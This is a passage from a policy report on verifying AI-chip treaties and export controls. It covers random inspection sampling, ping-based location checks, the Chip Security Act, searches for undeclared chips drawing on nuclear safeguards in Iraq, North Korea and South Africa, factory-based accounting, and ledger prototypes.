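| About 1.3 × 10^26 operations | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| About 1.3 × 10^28 operations | 412,000 | Not possible | 58 |

If there were 10 million chips, inspectors would have to check almost a quarter of them every year to catch a training run the size of GPT-3's. They would need only 58 checks to catch a run about 40,000 times larger.

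Several owners could defeat sampling by each contributing a few chips to one training run, especially if their government told them to. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

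### Missing, surplus and altered chips

Picking identifiers from a declaration cannot reveal chips that the owner left out of it. Baker, who adapts nuclear inspections to chips in more detail, therefore proposes three types of inspection for declared data centres and storage sites:

| Inspection | What inspectors do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Pick identifiers from the declaration and ask to see those chips | Declared chips that have gone |
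| Undeclared item | Count the chips in server rooms, read some of their identifiers and search other rooms | Chips that the owner did not declare |
| Tampering | Pick chips at random and examine their required features | Chips that someone has altered |

One visit could cover all three. The same formula works for surplus chips if the inspectors randomly sample rack positions instead of identifiers from the registry. If 500 of the 10,000 chips in a server room are not in the registry, reading the identifiers in 60 random positions gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

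But an owner is more likely to hide undeclared chips outside the server room. Baker would have inspectors compare the building with its declared design, look for hidden rooms, and examine rooms that should contain no chips. Meanwhile, other inspectors would watch the exits and check what people carried out. Cameras could monitor the areas without servers between visits. In a building with enough spare space, power and cooling for hidden chips, this search may well take longer than checking the sample.

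Baker calculates the number of checks with a variant of Shavit's formula:

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

The number of checks needed depends on the total number of chips, the number whose loss would matter, the desired chance of detection, and the number of inspection rounds a year. Baker assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90 percent chance of detection would then require between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year.

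Shavit's 232,000 checks fall within this range even though the assumed stock is 250 times smaller. Shavit wanted to catch a run that about 105 fast chips could complete in a year, whereas Baker's violation requires at least 10,000 chips. The number of inspectors a treaty needs therefore depends mainly on how small a violation they must catch.

### The same sums with the chips of 2026

The estimate in section 1 put the leading designers' chips at 20 million H100-equivalents, less than a hundredth of Baker's assumed stock. Treating each H100-equivalent as one chip, and keeping the 90 percent chance of detection, Baker's formula gives:

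| Missing chips that would matter | Checks a year among 20 million |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,250 | 36,800 |
| 314 | 147,000 |

The third row uses section 4's threshold, adjusted for three years of more efficient training. The last row gives Shavit's figure for 10^25 operations. Even that figure is comparable to the IAEA's workload, since Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 items and verify another 25,000 seals each year.

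Catching faster runs doesn't require more checks per year. Inspectors would need four rounds a year to catch the three-month run on 40,000 chips described in section 4, but each round would take only 1,150 checks because more chips would be missing.

Travel could cost more than the checks. If the 20 million chips were spread across 4,000 sites of 5,000 each, inspectors checking a random sample of 4,600 chips would have to visit about 2,700 sites, mostly to look at one or two chips. That is nearly as many visits as the IAEA makes in a year. With 400 sites of 50,000 chips, inspectors would visit almost every site and check about a dozen chips at each. Baker cites estimates from the early 2020s of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, not all of which had advanced AI chips.

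Inspectors could travel less by visiting one site in ten and checking more chips at each. This works if the cheat has taken a few chips from every site. But if the cheat has emptied two of the 4,000 sites, inspectors who visit 400 at random have an 81 percent chance of missing both, no matter how many chips they check at the sites they visit.

Inspections also interrupt work. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. With 4,600 checks, that comes to 460,000 chip-days, or about 0.006 percent of what 20 million chips can do in a year. The loss would be larger if inspectors stopped a server in the middle of a large training run. Halting 10,000 chips for one hour would lose 417 chip-days, about four times the 100 that Baker assumed per check. Inspectors could instead seal the server's rack and wait for the next scheduled pause.

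A harder problem is that honest owners lose chips too. The invented data centre in section 4 never found six of its chips, about 0.05 percent of the total. A theft of 10,000 chips from 20 million is also 0.05 percent. If honest losses were that common everywhere, a sample of 4,600 would turn up two or three missing chips in a year without any treaty violation. Inspectors would have to trace each one, and even a sample that was likely to include a missing chip might not be likely to prove fraud.

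### Short notice and frozen movements

All these calculations assume that the owner cannot bring missing chips back in time. Suppose 500 of 10,000 chips are missing and the inspectors send their list of 60 identifiers a day in advance. On average, only three of the chips on the list will be missing, and the owner can fetch them by car. If the inspectors choose the identifiers after they arrive, the owner has to bring back all 500 beforehand, enough to fill about 63 eight-chip servers.

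Even 63 servers fit in a few trucks, so the length of notice matters as well. Instead of the usual 24 hours or more, the IAEA can give as little as two hours' notice in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, according to Baker. For chips, a sound procedure might be:

1. The owner lodges a declaration before knowing whether an inspection is coming.
2. The inspectors arrive at short notice and stop all movements of chips in and out.
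3. They draw the identifiers at random.
4. The owner has a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to show them each chip.

An advance declaration prevents the owner from deleting missing chips from the list when inspectors arrive, but the owner can still claim that a missing chip left that morning. Baker proposes a minimum holding period to address this. If chips must stay at a site for, say, two weeks after arriving, and the owner must declare each shipment before it leaves, the owner can no longer use that excuse. Baker compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", which plant operators submit in advance so that inspectors can later compare them with what is on site.

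An owner with several sites can also hide missing chips by moving chips in before each inspection. Suppose two data centres each declare 10,000 chips but have only 9,500, and the owner keeps 500 spare chips in a truck. If inspectors read only labels, the owner can relabel the same 500 chips and show them at one site on Monday and at the other on Thursday. Attestation would expose the relabelling, but the owner could still run all 1,000 missing chips at a secret site and return each group of 500 for the day of its inspection. Inspecting both sites at once, or freezing movements at both until the inspectors have finished, would require the owner to return all 1,000 at the same time.

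If servers are sent to a neutral site for inspection, as Shavit suggests, an owner who has several days to send in a chosen server could use that time to retrieve it from somewhere other than its declared location. To prevent this, an inspector could go to the data centre, see the server in its rack and seal it before it leaves, but that would give up some of the privacy that made a neutral site attractive.

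### Location signals as a partial check

Remote checks can cover many more chips than inspectors can visit. CSET's researchers assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were each verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and one type of geolocation met all four criteria.

That type, ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a correctly signed answer after a round trip of five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away and cannot be in China. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The timing therefore closes much of the gap that section 5 found in queries over the internet.

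Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a declared data centre from a secret one across town. A chip that is switched off, in storage or cut off from outside networks doesn't respond. And if someone extracted a chip's key, a computer at the declared site could respond in its place.

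CSET also compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still acknowledged that pings have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up leads. Using inspections as a supplement makes sense for export controls, but a government breaking a treaty might spend heavily on extracting keys, so a treaty would need more inspections than CSET's cost comparison suggests.

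Nvidia already uses a similar method. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep checking products at customers' sites after shipment, and that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 percent of a stock of 20 million. Nvidia has not said when it will start requiring overseas cloud companies to track GPU locations.

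### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which would make checks on exported AI chips compulsory, was close to becoming law on December 4, 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence authorisation act with two other chip bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Senate Banking Committee chair's support, reported on December 3, was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures will probably pass. The leaders had not yet released the final text, which may differ from earlier versions.

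As Rehman explains, the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose from about four "chip security mechanisms", any one of which would satisfy the requirement. They include periodic on-site audits or inventories and ping-based location checks. The definition covers software, firmware and hardware mechanisms, so it would presumably also allow attestation.

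Within a year of the act's passage, Commerce would have to require a mechanism and issue a rule on reporting cases where a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not been diverted. This resembles the IAEA Board's standard in section 2, since a lack of evidence is enough to trigger a report. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the act passed in December 2026, they might not be required until December 2030. A separate clause would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a registry of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

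Rehman's main criticism is that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knows that auditors come every March can borrow chips to show them. Rehman has no legal background and describes the analysis as not deeply researched, but the criticism is correct about sampling, because the formula does not apply to an audit whose date or sample the owner can predict. However, "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations.

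Rehman also notes that an earlier version, from May 2025, gave Commerce 180 days instead of a year to require the basic mechanisms, and suspects that pressure from the chip industry explains the change. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip export provisions.

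Nvidia's best-known objection, made in August 2025, is that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a good argument against a switch that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but a much weaker one against the mechanisms in the March text. An audit adds nothing to the chip, and a timed query only requires the chip to sign an answer, which Nvidia's recent chips can already do. Any monitoring software creates some risk, but Nvidia considers Fleet Intelligence safe enough to require its own customers to use it, and has published it as open source.

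There is now little dispute that tracking is technically possible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable. The industry was opposing the bill at the time.

Sellers also worry about delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed background checks, now faced a new layer of compliance. He meant separate Commerce Department rules from November, which require licences for exports to Malaysia and four other countries, but location checks could cause similar complaints. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval, but the March text includes no such promise. Commerce could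 give honest companies a reason to want surprise inspections by offering faster licences to buyers who accept them.

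## Chips that were never declared

Audits and location checks start from a list of declared chips, so they miss any chip that is not on the list. Suppose a cloud company declares 10,000 chips at a data centre in Malaysia and keeps 5,000 unregistered chips in a building an hour's drive away. Inspectors could find all 10,000 declared chips genuine and in place, and the registry's log could pass every inclusion and consistency proof, but neither result would lead anyone to the second building.

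A cheat can choose the route with the least risk of detection, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance at its weakest point. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing that 5,000 declared chips were missing, but only a 20 percent chance of finding 5,000 undeclared ones, a careful cheat would face a risk of about 20 percent. States that sought nuclear weapons behaved in much this way. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard safeguards described in section 2, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while those safeguards applied to them.

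### Why website owners want their certificates logged

The main browsers refuse certificates that are missing from the public logs, so nobody needs to search the internet for them. A dishonest certificate authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but if an attacker uses it against someone with one of these browsers, that person will only see an error page.

This works because a certificate is useful only if somebody else accepts it. The browser belongs to the person the attacker wants to deceive, so the attacker cannot turn the check off. Where nobody checks, there is no pressure to log certificates. For example, most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not check whether a certificate has been logged.

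An undeclared chip works without anyone's acceptance. Its owner can install it in a server, and it will calculate as fast as a registered one. People who later use a model trained on it cannot tell which chips produced the model.

### Could an unregistered chip refuse to work?

A manufacturer could make its chips depend on registration. The strongest version would be activation, in which chips would leave the factory locked and the manufacturer would issue an unlocking code for each one only after the registry had an entry for it. Chips stolen on the way to the registrar would then be useless.

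Part of the technology exists. Secure boot is meant to let a chip run only approved firmware, and the approval normally comes from the chip's vendor. Baker and colleagues suggest that a vendor might be able to transfer this power to a treaty's inspectors. But if a chip needed activating only once, its owner could register it, unlock it and then smuggle it. To prevent that, the chip would need a licence that expires unless the owner renews it. Three of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include licensing through firmware.

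Refusing firmware updates would put less pressure on owners, because a chip with old firmware keeps working, though it would miss bug fixes and may lose compatibility with newer software. Refusing warranty repairs would put even less pressure on them. If 5 percent of 10,000 unregistered chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, about 8,600 would still work after three years. Buyers of smuggled chips have probably already accepted the risk of failures without warranty repairs.

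The main objection to locking chips is that the attacker would physically possess them. A browser's check runs on computers the attacker does not control, but a government with thousands of unregistered chips could take some apart in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions of these protections. A method that worked on one chip might also work on every chip of the same model.

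Nvidia's warning about kill switches is also a stronger objection to expiring licences than to audits, because an expiring licence is in effect a kill switch. Whoever controlled the licensing system could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder, but it might also let a government block action against itself.

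Activation could still be worthwhile for new chips, especially against ordinary smugglers. It would do nothing about unlocked chips that people already own, or about chips from a manufacturer that declined to take part.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA cannot make undeclared uranium useless, so it has had to learn how to look for it. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, yet it hid a weapons programme for about a decade. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) reports that Iraq did most of this work in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, a site the IAEA already knew about. Inspectors were there to verify declared material in declared installations, which they could do well without ever entering the undeclared buildings next door.

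According to Baker, the governments that designed the system accepted this gap because they tended to think that intelligence agencies would find any secret facility and that most states could not build a complete secret supply of nuclear fuel. Both assumptions have parallels for chips. For example, a government might accept a registry of declared data centres today because it expects its satellites to find any undeclared ones.

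Inspectors uncovered most of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave them access to any place, person or document. Even then, Iraq cleaned up buildings and hid equipment. Inspectors made unannounced visits and wiped surfaces for samples, which forced Iraq to admit parts of the programme by the summer of 1991. The Security Council had allowed 45 days to remove or destroy the banned material and equipment, but the work took until early 1994.

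A speaker in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, concludes that inspectors must also check declared sites for undeclared activities. For chips, that means searching every building on a data centre's campus, though this would not find chips in a building an hour away.

### North Korea's first declaration

The next case began with a false declaration. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on April 10, 1992, and the government submitted its initial report on May 4. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to the United Nations.

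Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from separating it. If both came from one reprocessing campaign, the samples should have matched each other and the time the fuel had reportedly spent in the reactor, but they did not. The analysis pointed to several campaigns, and so to more plutonium than North Korea had declared, though the IAEA could not tell whether the extra amount was grams or kilograms.

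The IAEA could find out by sampling the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but the IAEA calculated that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. It asked to take samples at two sites where it believed North Korea kept such waste. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground level.

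North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. On March 12, 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. Inspectors had found inconsistencies in the declaration in about three months, but 30 years later the IAEA still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete (IAEA, 2022), or say what was missing.

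Declared plutonium contained evidence of undeclared plutonium, but declared chips rarely provide similar evidence, though their identifiers might. An electronic chip identifier typically encodes the wafer and the die's position on it, so a registrar could look for dies missing from the registry. If a wafer had 60 dies and the registry listed 45, the factory would have to account for the other 15. Most missing dies would be rejects, so the registrar would need the factory's test records to recognise a suspicious gap.

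### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa cooperated with the IAEA, but verifying its past production was still difficult. It had enriched uranium for years before it signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991, and IAEA member states wanted to know whether its initial report covered everything. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team reconstructed the output of two enrichment plants:

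1. It compared the uranium-235 that had entered each plant with the amounts in the enriched product and in the depleted uranium left over.
2. It checked the declared production of the older plant against operating logs, transfers to other plants and electricity use.
3. It measured samples of the uranium that remained.
4. It visited the declared facilities and other places it had heard about, including a military site in the Kalahari Desert.

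The first step produced apparent discrepancies at both plants. Staff at the older plant had accounted carefully for enriched uranium, but had no proper measurement programme for depleted uranium because it was worth little. The other records agreed with the declared production, and in September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that anything was missing from the inventory.

In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then abandoned them. Workers had melted down the bombs' uranium before the safeguards agreement took effect. A former inspector told PNNL that South Africa had presented this metal to the IAEA as part of its initial inventory, but the government had not disclosed what the metal had been used for.

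The team then made further visits and examined thousands of operating records. It concluded, in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), that the older plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. Some uncertainty remained. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) reports that measuring the small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums took years longer and added to the declared stock.

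A similar investigation of past chip production could be more exact, because investigators would be counting separate objects. But it would depend just as much on old records. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep records for five years, but South Africa happened to have many from the mid-1970s. Governments that may later want a chip registry could start requiring manufacturers and sellers to keep production and sales records now.

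### The Additional Protocol and intelligence tips

The discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report to the IAEA on more places, including other buildings at nuclear sites, uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit those places and, with some restrictions, ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country.

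Inspectors can take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for particles of nuclear material. According to Baker, samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. Even so, a thorough assessment can take years. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol had any undeclared material.

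Inspectors also need to know where to take the samples. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation. In Iraq, the Security Council had given inspectors special powers. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

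Four cases are a small sample, and an Additional Protocol was in force in almost none of them. The count also oversimplifies North Korea's case, in which the IAEA's own samples first cast doubt on the declaration and outside information then helped the agency decide where to look. Tips and inspection rights are probably much more useful together than either is alone.

Inspectors were later absent from Iraq from the end of 1998 until late 2002, so they could not check tips there. In their absence, Baute recalls, people took pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value, and defectors could embellish or invent their stories. Satellite images could not settle whether the claims were true. In March 2003, after three months back in the country, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Baute wrote in 2004 that nothing found since the war had contradicted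 this.

### Searching for hidden data centres

Some of these nuclear methods would work for chips, but those that rely on physical traces would not:

| Nuclear method | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|
| Environmental samples | None known |
| Comparing plutonium with its waste | None known, though gaps in identifiers might help |
| Reconstructing past production | Records from chip factories and their suppliers |
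| Visits to undeclared sites | The same, if a treaty allows them |
| Satellite images | Useful for large data centres, poor for small ones |
| Intelligence tips and whistleblowers | The same |
| Monitoring purchases | Records of sales of chips, power equipment and cooling equipment |

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre must be to escape detection by satellite. A site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. These stand out because the building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers usually serve much larger buildings. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

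Those results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, the same range that Baker assumed a serious treaty violation would require. An owner could also divide the chips among several smaller buildings. Electricity records would help only a little, because factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

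### Counting from the factory

Chips are much easier to find before they are sold, because so few companies are involved in making them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

A registrar can therefore begin with production and ask where all the chips went. In this invented example, the registry has covered every new chip for one year:

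| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Finished chips reported by factories | 5,000,000 |
| Minus chips declared by their holders | 4,700,000 |
| Minus chips in transit or in sellers' stock | 180,000 |
| Minus chips destroyed in front of inspectors | 20,000 |
| **Chips that nobody has declared** | **100,000** |

Inspectors can use this balance to detect a gap without finding a hidden building. They also get a list of 100,000 identifiers and the first buyer of each chip. Some buyers will have filed their declarations late. If the other chips are still missing, inspectors can concentrate on the companies that last had them.

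The balance is accurate only if its first line is, so the registrar must also check the factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed that inspectors compare a registry with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. Memory shipments could provide another check. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, so five million declared chips use 40 million. If memory makers shipped 41.2 million stacks and packaging plants could account for only 800,000 of the rest as stock or scrap, the missing 400,000 would be enough for 50,000 unreported chips. A packaging plant would need a memory maker's help to hide those chips.

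Baker also describes ways to detect secret production. Instruments on chip-making machines could record how much the machines produce, and inspectors could look for undeclared machines inside a factory. Inspectors could also watch every exit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile plants, where 30 monitors lived nearby and checked anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Chips are far smaller, so the searches would have to be much more thorough.

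An entirely secret factory is unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. The system they describe would track each new chip from a known factory to a monitored data centre and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

### A root hash for TSMC's records

TSMC probably already has the most useful list for finding undeclared chips. nacicankaya proposes that the company arrange its records of chip identifiers in a Merkle tree, the structure described in section 3, and publish a new root hash whenever it adds a batch. The identifiers and the size of each batch would stay secret. If a government later needed the records, TSMC could show them to cleared inspectors, who would check them against the published hashes.

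In section 1, chip 4712 left the factory but nobody registered it. An inspector who compared the registry with TSMC's list would notice that the chip was missing from the registry. The root hash would only add evidence that nobody had removed chip 4712 from TSMC's list after the company published the hash.

nacicankaya's argument for acting now is that a hash is most credible if it is older than the dispute it helps to settle. Once a treaty or a criminal case depends on production figures, either side can allege that somebody put pressure on TSMC to change them. Insiders are another concern. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets, and investigators found that they had photographed over 1,000 confidential images from company screens. An employee with similar access might erase records to help smugglers. This argument is strong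 because publishing a hash costs almost nothing, while a hash published in 2030 cannot show what the records contained in 2026.

A root hash cannot show that the original list was complete. If TSMC left out 50,000 chips before calculating the hash, every later proof would still be valid. nacicankaya considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and hide it from both outsiders and potential whistleblowers. This is a good argument for chips made years ago, but it is weaker for future chips, because anyone who wants to hide them will know to leave them off the list from the start. For those chips, inspectors would need to compare TSMC's list with independent figures, such as memory shipments.

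The list would also include dies that failed testing, so inspectors would need the test records and a record of which dies each package contains. Otherwise they might search for thousands of chips that a factory had thrown away.

Chips made by companies other than TSMC are a larger gap. TSMC has no records of the AI chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese company SMIC makes. SMIC could publish root hashes too, but they would do little to reassure a suspicious American government unless inspectors could also check the factory's production. This gap matters less for export controls, which aim to keep foreign chips out of China, but a treaty that covered only TSMC's chips would leave China free to build up an uncounted stock of its own.

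A production record also doesn't show what happened to a chip after its sale, which nacicankaya acknowledges is the harder question. One solution is for each company in the supply chain to sign a statement, tied to the chip's identifier, when it passes the chip on. Investigators would still have to find the chip in a secret data centre before they could use these statements to identify the last company that admitted to having it.

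### Chips sold before the registry exists

If a registry opened tomorrow, millions of chips would already be in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

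A million chips is only 5 percent of the total, but it is 100 times the lower number that Baker assumed for a serious violation. It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records and any government registries, and suggests recalling some of the chips to add security features. Scher and Thiergart would use cameras or other monitoring to show that chips stay in place after inspectors have confirmed the first declarations. Like the IAEA's initial report, such a census would be the starting point for every later balance. The registrar should therefore compare it with sales records before accepting it,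 as well as check that the declared chips are present.

Owners will be less willing to declare their chips if doing so has serious consequences for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would require owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not adequately verify. An owner who expected this would have a strong reason to hide some chips before the census. A registry that at first asked only for identifiers and locations would probably receive more honest declarations, and governments could add stricter rules later.

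Smuggled chips are even harder to account for, because declaring them would mean admitting a crime. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 equals almost half of the million that may remain unaccounted for, although the two groups may overlap only partly. Under a treaty, China could declare these chips along with its others, and the United States could agree not to ask how they got there. South Africa's declaration is a partial precedent, since the IAEA could account for the uranium before it knew about the bombs. Such an amnesty would be much harder to justify under export controls, because it would reward the smuggling that the controls are meant to prevent.

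Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would probably not solve the problem, because training methods may improve faster than the chips fail. Without an amnesty, the registry should list each missing chip with its last known holder, so investigators have a lead if it turns up at a repair shop, in a resale or during an inspection.

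## Confidential reports, public logs and the ledger trials in nuclear safeguards

A repair shop can recognise a missing chip only if it can look up the chip's number. A public registry would let any shop, buyer or journalist do this, but it would also reveal to competitors and foreign governments who holds which chips. Nuclear accountancy avoids this kind of disclosure by keeping safeguards reports confidential, whereas Certificate Transparency logs work only because anyone can read the entries.

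### Why safeguards reports are secret

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the template agreement described in section 2, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The IAEA may not publish what it learns or pass it to any other state, organisation or person. But it can give specific details to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them, and the Board can publish summaries if the states concerned agree.

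Companies and governments both want this secrecy. Competitors could learn from a fuel company's shipping records who its customers are and how much it produces. Thieves would want to know about storage areas, transport routes and delivery dates.

Confidentiality means that very few people can check the records. Plant operators, national authorities and international inspectors each keep their own copies. *Verifiable Safeguards Records (VSR) for Nuclear Material Accountancy* (Reilly, 2026) reports that they seldom compare these copies, so a difference can go unnoticed for a long time. Outsiders never see the entries, so they couldn't post about a suspicious uranium shipment on a forum, as somebody did with the certificates for 1.1.1.1.

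### What a public list of chips would reveal

If a public registry showed 12,000 new chips moving from a server maker to a cloud company in March, the server maker's rivals would learn the size of the order and could compete for the next one. Rivals of an AI developer could see how many chips it had and guess when it would train a larger model. The chips' addresses would help thieves and saboteurs, and would help an enemy choose targets in a war. Governments would probably refuse to list the chips in military and intelligence data centres.

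Some of this information is already public. Epoch AI has traced most AI chips to their owners but far fewer to specific buildings, so publishing each company's total would reveal much less than publishing addresses.

Public identifiers would also help forgers. Anyone who filled a warehouse with dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case, could copy the identifiers registered for that warehouse onto new labels.

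However, a secret registry would prevent many outsiders from helping to check it. A company could not see that someone had registered a fake sale in its name, for example. Researchers could not compare a site's declared chips with its electricity supply. One compromise is a lookup service that accepts a single chip number and returns only whether someone has reported that chip missing. This would be enough for the repair shop. The registrar would have to limit queries so that nobody could try millions of numbers.

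### PNNL's matching prototype

Nuclear researchers have already tried to combine confidential accounts with tamper-evident records. Most of their trials used a *distributed ledger*, a database that several parties copy and update under common rules. A blockchain is one type. In a *permissioned* ledger, only approved participants can join, and the rules can limit what each sees.

In 2017, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) identified states' possible refusal to share even encrypted data with one another as the main obstacle to using ledgers in safeguards. If states did refuse, the technology might have little or no use there. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues assessed seven possible uses in *Evaluating Safeguards Use Cases for Blockchain Applications* (2018). They found that ledgers offered some benefits but were not necessarily a unique solution, which made further investment questionable.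 They still recommended more work on two uses, matching shipments with receipts and tracking cylinders of uranium.

Matching transfer reports looked promising because analysts do so much of it by hand. In *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) reported that the IAEA's software matched 95 percent of domestic transfer reports but only 25 percent of foreign ones, leaving analysts to deal with the other 75 percent themselves.

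The PNNL team built its prototype with Hyperledger Fabric, a software framework for permissioned blockchains, and tested it on simulated reports. When a plant reported a receipt, the program looked for a shipment with the same batch name, the same element and the right pair of material balance areas. It then scored the match:

Match score = 1 − mass penalty − time penalty − items penalty

Small differences in mass and delays of up to 60 days did not lower the score. Suppose a plant ships ten cylinders and its customer reports nine of them three weeks later. The delay would not affect the score, but the missing cylinder would lower it because both the mass and the number of items would differ. The program would label the match "partial" and show why, so inspectors would know what to look for on their next visit.

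The team expected a ledger to bring three benefits: faster matching, scores that help plan inspections, and a tamper-evident record of how the IAEA resolved each case. It concluded that ordinary software could provide the first two and that only the record needed the ledger. The record does not require a blockchain, however, because a log like the one in section 3 is also tamper-evident.

The prototype could not show whether a ledger would raise the 25 percent figure, because its data were invented and the team left out cases in which a plant splits, merges or renames batches. Two users also could not work on the same ledger from different computers. Most seriously, the prototype could find matches only if every national authority could read the others' records, which Frazar and colleagues acknowledged would not be feasible in real safeguards. They blamed the development software, and a fuller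 version might have let only the IAEA see both sides of a transfer.

### SLUMBAT and SLAFKA

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Australia led the next two trials. In *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, Yu, Putra and colleagues (2021) describe a permissioned blockchain for two countries that trade nuclear fuel, with their national regulators and an international regulator. They found that the ledger could give each participant different access, remove the need to report the same information twice, and simplify matching.

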